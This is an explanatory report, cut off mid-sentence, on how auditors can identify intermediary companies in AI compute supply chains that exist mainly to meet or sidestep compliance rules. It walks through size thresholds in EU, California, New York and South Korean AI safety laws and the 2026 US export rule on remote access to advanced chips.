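# Auditing AI compute arrangements for intermediaries that exist mainly to satisfy compliance rules

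## What is a nominal intermediary in AI computing?

A nominal intermediary is a company that has little function of its own and whose main effect is to change which legal rule applies, or to satisfy a rule on paper. In AI computing, it sits between the firms that make specialized chips and the developers that train and run models on them. It may be a reseller, a subsidiary or a cloud partner. It can make a legal difference because governments have tied many rules on advanced AI to facts that a corporate structure can alter, such as how much computing power a developer uses, its revenue, or the country where its parent company is headquartered. An extra company in the chain can move a transaction across a threshold, the point at which a legal duty begins, while the same people keep using the same machines.

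Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. Regulators measure it in two ways. One is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations, performed in a training run, which grows as the run continues. The other, used in US export controls, is total processing performance (TPP), which measures a chip's speed. Aggregate TPP is the sum across a group of chips, regardless of how long they are used. For example, the US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips applies above 12 million aggregate TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

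### From the chip designer to the AI developer

The chain begins with a chip designer, most often Nvidia. Nvidia's annual filing for fiscal 2026 divides its buyers into direct customers, which contract with Nvidia, and indirect customers, which buy through direct customers. Direct customers include makers of boards and servers, distributors, system integrators (firms that assemble complete systems), cloud companies and AI model makers. Cloud companies and model makers also appear among the indirect customers, so Nvidia's sales records may not name the firm that runs the chips. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), citing the filing, reports that one direct customer accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue that year and another for 14 percent. If either is a server maker, its share probably covers machines for many firms that Nvidia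 never invoiced.

The machines go from the server maker or distributor to a data center. The building's owner supplies space, power and cooling, and sometimes owns the servers too. The cloud operator installs the servers and rents out their use. It is the typical compute provider, a general term for a company that makes AI computing hardware available to others. The largest operators include Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Neoclouds are newer, smaller operators that mostly serve AI customers. The research group Epoch AI names CoreWeave as the largest neocloud, and *CEO Michael Intrator's 2025 Letter to Shareholders* reports that CoreWeave has 43 data centers and that nine of the ten leading model providers use it. A reseller may then buy capacity from the operator and sell it under its own name, and there may be several resellers between the operator and the AI developer.

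The table gives the usual position of each party, though one firm often fills several of these places.

| Party | Contracts | Hardware | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Sales to direct customers | None after the sale | Orders and shipments |
| Server maker | Purchase from the designer, sale to a distributor or operator | Until delivery | Serial numbers, delivery addresses |
| Distributor | Purchase and resale | Briefly, or never | Orders, the buyer's stated purpose |
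| Data-center owner | Lease or service contract with the operator | Building and power supply, sometimes servers | Electricity use, visits to the site |
| Cloud operator | Rental to a developer or reseller | Servers | Hours, configuration, power draw, network traffic |
| Reseller | Purchase of capacity, rental to a user | Usually none | Invoices, its own customer's details |
| AI developer | Rental from an operator or reseller | None, unless it owns data centers | Its own code, data and training logs |

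The cloud operator holds the records that are valuable to an auditor. For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) read the privacy policies of large and small compute providers and interviewed six of them. Providers already hold customer details such as names, payment data and internet addresses, much of which a customer can fake. They also hold billing data on the type of hardware and hours of use, which a customer can hardly alter. Many monitor power draw and traffic between machines to keep the equipment working properly. Providers do not ordinarily look at a customer's code or data. They see even less when the customer rents bare machines and installs all the software, although they still control the network.

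An operator can use these records to estimate how many operations a job, a customer or a group of companies has used (compute accounting). The simplest method multiplies the chips' peak speed by the rental time and an assumed utilization rate. The operator can also try to infer from usage data whether the hardware is training a model, running one or doing something else (workload classification). A reseller with no machines can do neither unless the operator shares the data.

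Nobody sees the whole chain. Epoch AI tracks who owns AI compute, but it has no definitive breakdown and assigns a significant minority of that compute to "Other".

### Three forms

Some nominal intermediaries keep each party below a size threshold. Suppose that a duty begins at 100 units of compute and a group of companies needs 150. If two affiliates (companies where one controls the other, or both have the same controller) rent 75 each, neither reaches the threshold. Dividing work between accounts, companies or providers like this is called compute structuring, a name that comes from banking. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recounts that when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers began to break larger sums into smaller ones. An intermediary of this type need not hide anything about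 itself. Each company may have a proper registration and each invoice may be correct, and any violation appears only when the companies' compute is added together. A law that counts affiliates' compute together covers this case in principle, but the authority still has to learn that the companies are affiliates.

Other intermediaries supply a status that a rule requires or rewards. Where a law requires foreign firms to appoint a local representative, the status is having one. More often it is a headquarters in the right country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, rewards this status in its November 2026 export rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule waives a new license requirement for chips bound for five countries if the recipient or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership)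 has its headquarters in the United States and the seller files certain reports. An American headquarters is therefore valuable regardless of the quantity of compute. An order form may not show whether a firm's managers work in the United States or the firm only has a registered address there.

The hardest nominal intermediary to recognize is probably a company that takes on a reporting or checking duty without the information to fulfil it. Even among honest firms, the duty can easily fall to one company while another holds the information. US rules on chip exports to China, in the Federal Register (2026) for January 15, require the company that finally receives the chips to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks against unauthorized remote use. These checks cover a customer's identity, owners and purpose, before and during the business relationship. But the exporter prepares the license application,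 and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* advises exporters to compile lists of remote users in certain countries. The data center operator has those lists. A large exporter can insist on seeing them, but a small trading company between the two can do little more than sign the form and repeat what the operator tells it.

The November rule makes this arrangement somewhat harder to use. A data center that cannot or will not supply enough information about its customers raises a red flag, a sign of possible violation that the exporter must resolve before the transaction goes ahead, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the consequence more strictly, warning suppliers that a refusal creates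 a presumption that they know of a prohibited use.

Whether a nominal intermediary breaks a rule depends on how the rule treats affiliates, indirect supply and control. The definition depends on effect, not motive, so a company can become nominal by accident, for example if its real business fails and only its license remains.

### Why intermediaries are common anyway

A lender that finances a large chip purchase will often want the chips held in a separate company, so that it, and not the borrower's other creditors, can seize them if the borrower fails. That company holds title to the chips and carries the debt, and the lender might not make the loan without it. It can still look nominal from the outside, because it may have no employees, no office and a single customer.

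Arrangements that look circular can have a similar explanation. Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave and has promised to pay for capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others, under a $6.3 billion agreement that runs until April 2032. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* describes Nvidia as an insurer of demand, whose promise lowers the risk of empty racks and makes new data centers easier to finance. An auditor who saw only the invoices would see Nvidia renting back chips it had sold, but not this reason for doing so.

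Other intermediaries exist because of local law. A country may want a domestic company to hold the operating license or employ the staff, so a foreign cloud operator needs a subsidiary or a partner there. Still others exist to resell spare capacity. A developer that has reserved chips for three years and finishes training early has good reason to sell the remaining time, and a broker who knows the market will find a buyer faster than the developer can.

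An odd corporate history also doesn't establish that a company is a nominal intermediary. Contrary Research's *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive the AI Boom* lists the shoemaker Allbirds, a whiskey importer, a recruitment website and a TV production company among the new entrants. Finding a whiskey importer in the chain is a good reason to ask where its machines are, but it isn't enough to conclude that it has none.

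Timing also matters, because the law on renting compute across borders was unclear for years. Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they appeared free to rent time on them in other countries, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, and data centers in Southeast Asia grew up to serve them. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The agency now maintains that supplying chips for such rentals has been a violation since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements contestable. A company's presence between a Malaysian data center and a Chinese customer in 2024 therefore does not show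 whether it was evading the rules or relying on the agency's published advice.

### Compute providers as regulatory intermediaries

In the study of regulation, "intermediary" has an older and more respectable meaning, which is a private firm that applies government rules to its own customers. Governments have long relied on such firms. Airlines check passengers' identities and deny boarding. In some countries, telephone and internet companies must retain data on customers' activity for a fixed period. Banks verify customers' identities, keep records and act to stop illicit payments.

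Egan and Heim drew on the banks in 2023, when they proposed KYC checks for customers who rent very large amounts of compute. Providers would identify the customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it whoever appears on its papers. Egan and Heim took over a US Treasury definition that covers anyone with substantial control or at least 25 percent of the ownership. Heim and colleagues widened the idea the following year into four roles for compute providers:

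- securing the facilities, and with them the models and data inside
- keeping records of who used how much
- verifying identities and the broad type and size of large computing jobs
- enforcing the rules, in the last resort by cutting off a customer's access

They rated record keeping and closing accounts as highly feasible with existing tools, and identity checks and the detection of large training runs as likely feasible. Security was good enough against opportunists but not against a well-funded, expert attacker. Providers could not check which data or model a customer used without looking at confidential material. The proposal's case study was Executive Order 14110, a 2023 order under which US providers were to report foreign customers who trained very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the four roles remain a way to describe what a provider could do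 for a regulator.

The banking precedent is less reassuring than it sounds. Egan and Heim note that for more than a decade after 1972, US regulators did not enforce the duty to report large transactions, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Banks had the transactions on their own books, whereas a nominal compute provider has no machines to secure and its records are invoices. It can verify a customer's passport but not the customer's workload, and it has to ask the upstream operator to cut anyone off. The operator can meter usage, but it may regard the reseller as its customer and check no further. Both firms can then have complete files that don't show who is training what.

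Heim and colleagues saw part of this problem. They describe compute providers as "pass-throughs" that need oversight themselves, and propose spot checks, a registry of chip sales and perhaps licenses for providers. They worried mainly about collusion, because a provider and an AI developer that are the same firm or close partners both gain from a false report. Rules that keep the two independent and rewards for whistleblowers are sensible answers to collusion, but they do much less about an independent provider that has nothing to report. Egan and Heim also leave open how a regulator, which knows less about the technology than the firms do, would notice that a provider was failing in its duties.

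One response is to extend the duty along the chain. Egan and Heim would have providers investigate "sublessors" where relevant, and the 2024 US proposal on customer identification covered both American cloud companies and their foreign resellers. But this increases the number of firms that owe a report without giving any of them the operator's usage data. The November 2026 rule, as WilmerHale describes it, instead places obligations on both the companies that supply the hardware and those that possess it after export, including data-center operators outside the United States, so at least one party with a duty also has the usage data.

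## Which AI safety laws depend on size thresholds?

The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have AI safety laws that impose heavier duties above a certain size. Unlike the November 2026 export rule, these laws apply to the company that develops an AI model or puts it on the market. Buying computing time through a reseller therefore rarely changes which safety law applies. A separate company matters more when it does part of the training, collects part of the revenue or markets the finished model under its own name.

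| Law | Who bears the duty | Size test | Affiliates and contractors | Duty on the compute provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Company that develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it in the EU | More than 10^25 FLOP over the model's life | No affiliate test; work on the company's behalf counts | None |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developer of the model, with more duties for large developers | More than 10^26 operations; "large" also means revenue above $500 million | Affiliates' revenue counts; no express rule on contractors | None |
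| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California, but a group acting together can count as one developer | None |
| South Korea AI Basic Act (in force) | Companies that develop or use AI | At least 10^26 FLOP, with further risk criteria; separate tests for a local representative | Revenue test uses headquarters' sales | None specific |

All four laws count the total number of operations used in training. Some commentary, including WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) and Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, wrongly describes the unit as operations per second. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations per second, would reach 10^25 operations in about 12 days and 10^26 in about 116 days.

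### The European Union: one model, one count

The EU's AI Act applies its size threshold to the model, regardless of who owns the computers used to train it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. The company responsible for the model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The Act calls this company the "provider", but this report uses "model provider" to avoid confusion with firms that rent out compute.

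The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these provisions. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness, and companies whose models were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

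A model provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects a first estimate before the main training run, because developers plan these runs and reserve the hardware in advance. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it was estimated. An auditor can compare the notification's date with the dates of the cloud contracts. A company that reserved enough capacity in March for a run well above 10^25 FLOP will struggle to explain why it learned only in September that its model would reach the threshold.

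The cumulative count starts with the large initial training run and includes all later development by the model provider or on its behalf, before and after release, so contractors' work counts toward the same total. If one company commissions a model from another and puts it on the market, the company that commissioned it is the provider. If a consortium commissions the model, the provider is usually its coordinator. A website that only hosts the model for download does not become the provider.

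A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. If the company can neither learn nor estimate the original compute, the test uses one third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that exceeds the compute limit when modifying such a model takes on the full systemic-risk duties, including notification.

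The duty to notify can therefore depend on whether the second company is independent. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company adds 2 × 10^24. If the second acts on the first's behalf, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the first must notify. If the second acts for itself, its share is less than a third of the original compute, and it would not normally become a provider. The Act's definition of a provider doesn't mention affiliates, so common ownership alone does not settle the question. The Commission judges case by case and treats control of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) as a potentially important factor. An auditor would probably learn most by checking who gave the instructions, who paid and who could use the resulting model.

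Model providers outside the EU must appoint an authorized representative established there before they put a model on the EU market. Free open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Sometimes a developer outside the EU supplies a model to another non-EU firm, which builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. The developer is still the provider unless it has clearly excluded use on the EU market, in which case the firm selling the product becomes the provider. That firm may then have to give the Commission a compute figure that only the developer can calculate reliably. Some intermediaries are nominal because they are responsible for reporting information they don't have.

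The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it, and fine the provider. A company whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

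### California and New York: the model, then the group's revenue

California's SB 53, which the governor approved on September 29, 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), uses a compute threshold and then a revenue threshold. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started training, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send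 the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use.

New York's definitions are now nearly the same as California's. The original RAISE Act combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment she signed in March 2026 replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives frontier developers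 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, far less than California does.

In both laws, control over an affiliate can run "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries," so two companies can still be affiliates when a holding company sits between them. Neither law sets a minimum ownership percentage for control, so an auditor has to look at voting rights, board appointments and contracts as well as shares.

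To see the clause's effect, suppose company A trained a frontier model, company B sells access to it, and each had revenue of $300 million last year.

| Method | Revenue compared with $500 million | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B separately | $300 million and $300 million | A owes only the basic duties |
| A and B as affiliates | $600 million | A is a large frontier developer |

B does not become a frontier developer in either case, because it trained nothing. But the companies' combined revenue is harder to determine if B paid A $120 million for access to the model, because the same customers' money then appears in both companies' accounts. Adding the two revenues gives $600 million. Consolidated accounts, which remove sales within a group, would show $480 million, below the threshold. The laws refer to the gross revenue that the companies "collectively had" and don't specify how to treat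 internal sales. Until a regulator or court does, an auditor should calculate both figures and check whether the internal price was genuine.

The affiliate clause combines affiliates' revenue but not their compute. Under both laws, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. But the definition of a frontier developer also refers to the compute that "the person" has used or intends to use, which leaves room for dispute when several companies share the work.

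New York partly closes this gap because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a person to include a group of persons acting in concert. Two companies with different owners could therefore count as one developer if they trained a model under a joint plan. California's definitions have no equivalent. In both laws, the phrase "initiated the training" may cover a company that pays a contractor to train its model, although neither law mentions contractors.

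New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with an office in its Department of Financial Services. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent or did in the previous five years. That is much stricter than the 25 percent threshold in the Treasury definition that Egan and Heim adopted for compute customers. For a publicly traded company, however, the statement must list only owners of 50 percent or more. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or other important facts change.

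These filings will help an auditor with companies that acknowledge being large. A company that reports $450 million in revenue and no affiliates files nothing, though its ownership most needs checking. The New York State Senate text requires the office to publish a list of the developers that have filed, so competitors and researchers can notice who is missing. The specific penalty for not filing is modest, at $1,000 a day or $365,000 a year. The company would also owe its unpaid share of the office's costs and any other penalty under the act.

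### South Korea: a compute test and a local representative

South Korea would begin enforcing its AI Basic Act on January 22, 2026 (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, Korea Herald). The law covers AI business operators, a term broad enough for almost any company in the industry. But its obligations fall on operators that develop AI and those that use it, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. A compute provider that only rents out machines appears to fall outside both groups.

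South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT classifies AI systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP in total as high-performance AI. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that their operators may have to maintain a risk-management plan throughout the system's life, protect users and report the results to the ministry. Reaching the compute threshold may not be enough for a system to be classified this way, though. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that combined the threshold with risk-based criteria. The US International Trade Administration lists the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights as criteria alongside compute. If a system must meet all three, an operator above 10^26 FLOP can still dispute its classification on grounds that compute usage records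 can't settle.

Separate thresholds decide whether a foreign company without an office in Korea needs a domestic representative. IAPP gives three alternatives:

- total annual revenue above 1 trillion won, or about $662 million at the International Trade Administration's exchange rate
- revenue from AI services above 10 billion won, or about $6.6 million
- at least one million daily users in Korea, which the draft decree averaged over three months, according to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*

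The second of these is about a hundredth of the first, so a fairly small AI company could need a representative while remaining far below the compute threshold. The Asia Business Daily reported that the draft decree measured total sales at the company's headquarters, so a large foreign company would not fall below the limit just because its local sales operation was small. A headquarters test doesn't establish whether sales by a sister company also count.

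The draft also allowed the representative to be a Korean company or a law firm. Such a representative's lack of other business is not a sign of evasion, because the law doesn't require it to have any. It would still look nominal by almost any measure, since it has no chips or engineers and fills the role only because the law requires someone to. An auditor therefore learns more by testing whether the representative can get an answer from the foreign company's staff, and whether the foreign company gave it accurate figures.

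### Should the law count the model or the company?

The $500 million test gives the California and New York laws a partly company-based trigger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes going further. Its sample trigger would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one, regardless of its individual models.

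Ball and Ramakrishnan first argue that training compute is a weak sign of danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved when it had more time to reason, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it almost certainly fell below the usual 10^26 threshold. Much of the gain came from inference, the computing done when a model answers, which a training threshold doesn't count.

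They also doubt that regulators can keep a workable definition of training compute for long. A rule has to specify whether to count the compute a developer uses to generate training data for another model, restart a failed run from a saved copy, or run an experiment that brings no improvement and is abandoned. If states choose different answers, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another. Some risks, such as the theft of a research secret or an employee sabotaging safety systems, also aren't tied to any one model.

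The case for basing thresholds on training compute is mostly practical. Training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily before training starts. The European Commission calls it an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present. A compute threshold also covers a new company that has borrowed or raised billions and trained an advanced model but earned almost nothing. Under the $500 million revenue test, that company would have only the basic duties until its sales grew. The research spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would cover it, which is a good reason to prefer spending to revenue if a law must use a company-based trigger.

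Without an affiliate clause, a company-based trigger is the easier of the two to avoid on paper, because a second company can receive part of the revenue or spending while the same staff run the same model. Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate this objection and point to existing legal remedies. Courts can "pierce the veil" of a company to reach its owners, and bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labor law can treat several firms as one enterprise, and banking regulators look for common control. They add that few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier, so bad-faith restructuring would be obvious. This argument is convincing for firms that everyone already watches, but much less so for a company whose size the regulator doesn't yet know, which is where the threshold matters most.

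The affiliate clauses in California and New York are more useful to an auditor than veil piercing because they require proof only of control, not of abuse. They do not cover an independent partner that earns the money under a contract. But revenue can be checked against records held by customers, banks, tax offices and financial auditors, most of whom have no stake in whether the company meets the AI threshold. Research spending is harder to verify because the company decides which salaries and machines count as advanced AI spending.

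A compute threshold is hard to avoid by moving a job to another company, because the move does not reduce the operations that went into the model, at least where the law counts work done on the developer's behalf. But the developer reports the figure and makes the first decision about which runs to include, and none of the four laws requires the cloud operator to confirm it. An understated count could go unnoticed for years if nobody compared it with the operator's usage records. A revenue threshold that counts affiliates is therefore probably harder to avoid through paperwork alone. A compute threshold could be as hard to avoid if authorities had routine access to compute providers' records.

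California and New York combine the tests in a way that favors companies, because the fullest duties apply only to developers that meet both. Applying those duties to developers that meet either test would cover more cases, including an advanced model from a company with little revenue, but it would also burden large firms that have no such model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention both designs without choosing between them. They concede that a high company-based threshold will miss dangerous capabilities if those spread to small companies with cheap models, a limit that neither design removes.

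### Proposed corrections to the compute count

Developers have legitimate ways to get more capability from less training, and a model built this way counts as smaller under a raw measure of training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four of these methods and proposes a correction for each. Its American example is Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked, but the newer laws have the same counting problem.

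Researchers found that fine-tuning improved a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 percent, once the fine-tuning reached 14.4 percent of the initial training compute. They therefore recommended counting fine-tuning toward a model's training compute when it exceeds 15 percent of the initial amount. California and New York chose a simpler, stricter rule that counts all fine-tuning by the developer. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered companies that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

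Pistillo and Villalobos would also adjust the computing count when a developer uses an existing model to train a new one, or enlarges a trained model instead of starting again. The regulator would consider a saving of up to about tenfold in the first case and 20 to 76 percent in the second. Finally, they propose considering inference, because a model that uses much more computing on each answer can match one with far more training.

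Adjustments of this size could decide many cases. Suppose a model used 4 × 10^24 FLOP and drew on an older one. If the regulator assumes a tenfold saving, it counts the model as 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold. If it assumes a twofold saving, the figure is 8 × 10^24, and the model stays below. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that current estimates come from experiments not designed to measure these savings. The corrected figure might follow a model's capabilities more closely, but it would be harder to audit, because a cloud operator's records can show only the operations that took place and the correction depends on those the developer avoided.

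By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. According to the AGORA text, the department must consider whether a company can tell early that the law covers it, how complicated it is to determine this, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. A revenue test with an affiliate clause is fairly simple to apply and fairly easy for outsiders to verify. A correction factor for reused models would be complicated and hard to verify unless developers also had to disclose which earlier models they built on.

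## What do US export rules require of overseas data centers?

US export controls apply to the hardware, regardless of who trains a model on it. Since November 19, 2026, a supplier has needed a license to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data center if it knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to companies from certain countries. This is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects public comments until January 2027. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to circumvent existing chip restrictions. Following a presidential order, the official text uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI.

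The restricted countries, as Katten calls them, are Macau and the members of Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them.

### When a supplier needs a license

The requirement covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It applies to the most advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. The data center can be in any foreign country, including a close ally. A National Law Review (2026) article points out that the text does not cover data centers inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips installed there.

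"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by avoiding certainty. A seller that knows of the restricted use also can't avoid the rules by building American chips into a foreign server, because the usual exemption for foreign products with a small enough share of US content doesn't apply. BIS decides license applications case by case.

The main exclusion is for compute that a restricted company uses only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that ranks products in an online shop. A system that also generates new text or images does not qualify. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), anyone using the exclusion must report to BIS the restricted company's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks behind the claim. An auditor can compare the TPP figure with the operator's records fairly easily,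 but confirming exclusive use is much harder because the same chips could rank products by day and train a language model at night.

### Counting to 12 million

A chip's TPP starts from its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, each of which is one multiplication and one addition. The calculation doubles that rate, expressed in trillions per second, and multiplies it by the number of bits in each number processed. For an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, the doubled rate is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The threshold then falls between two whole numbers of chips:

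- 757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824
- 758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656

The 758th chip brings the total to 12,000,656, just above the 12 million threshold. Reaching the threshold takes fewer chips if they are newer, according to the National Law Review's calculations.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
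| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

An inventory that lists "800 GPUs" without naming the chip model is therefore of little use near the limit. The limit is also low by recent standards. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded, would have allowed 26.9 million TPP per customer per year without a license.

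Rental time doesn't affect TPP, so a restricted company that rents 757 H100s for a year stays below the control's threshold, while one that rents 758 for a week appears to exceed it. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations in a year, close to the EU's threshold of 10^25. The control counts only the access that restricted companies get, so a center with 50,000 H100s and no direct or indirect restricted users has a counted TPP of zero.

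### When the rule adds customers together

The rule counts access at one data center or across "linked data centers." Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Katten's summary uses "or" instead of "and", so two sites that only copy each other's backups would count as linked under Katten's wording but not under Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers. An auditor should check any such separation in network settings and job records, because an organization chart won't show whether the sites still share work.

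Suppose three resellers rent 300 H100s each. Each has 4,749,600 TPP, and any two together have 9,499,200, which is below the threshold. All three together have 14,248,800, which exceeds it. Whether the rule combines their totals depends on who uses the chips and where the chips are.

| Who uses the 900 chips | Where the chips are | Does the rule add them? |
|---|---|---|
| One restricted company, through all three resellers | One data center, or linked ones | Yes |
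| One restricted company, through all three resellers | Three unlinked data centers | Apparently not |
| Three separate restricted companies | One data center, or linked ones | Unclear |
| Companies with no restricted owners, customers or partners | Anywhere | No restricted access to add |

The first case is clear because the control covers access provided "to or for" a restricted company, directly or indirectly, so the number of resellers in between makes no difference. In the second case the company has the same amount of compute, but each center provides only 300 chips, and the text gives no basis for adding together centers that aren't linked. This is a weakness in the rule, since no single operator would see the total.

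The third case is the one lawyers most agree is unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule does not clearly resolve whether operators must combine the compute of separate restricted customers, and Morrison Foerster lists the method of adding among the main issues for public comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's descriptions of the control support both readings, since one passage refers to compute for "an entity" with a restricted headquarters and another to compute for "companies." The control itself, as quoted by Legal 500, uses the plural. That slightly favors combining them, though drafters often use a plural without meaning a combined total.

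The argument for adding the three companies' totals together is stronger if they share a parent. In the preamble, its official explanation of the rule, BIS gives preventing avoidance "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs" as a reason for the ownership checks. A cautious operator would add together the totals for all its restricted customers, related or not, and record its method. An auditor should report both the largest single total and the combined one, because BIS could still adopt either.

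### Parents, owners and indirect users

The ultimate-parent test is older than the remote-access rule. BIS has required licenses for advanced chips going to restricted companies' overseas subsidiaries since November 2023. Its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether that requirement still applied, but BIS guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed that it does, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary is therefore a restricted company even if all its staff and machines are in Singapore.

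The checks that BIS expects are wider than this test because they must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a data center's customer. For example, a person living in Shanghai might own 60 percent of a company with a real headquarters in Singapore and no parent company. On a literal reading, the company is not restricted, but the checks would still identify it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets this as an expansive reading of "ultimate parent" that considers control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and describes the license requirement itself as covering companies that people in restricted countries own or control. Since the lawyers differ, an auditor's file should record the headquarters, the ultimate parent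 and the controlling owners as separate facts.

An unrestricted customer can also bring a data center within the rule. According to the preamble, access counts as being "for" a restricted company if the customer does any of the following:

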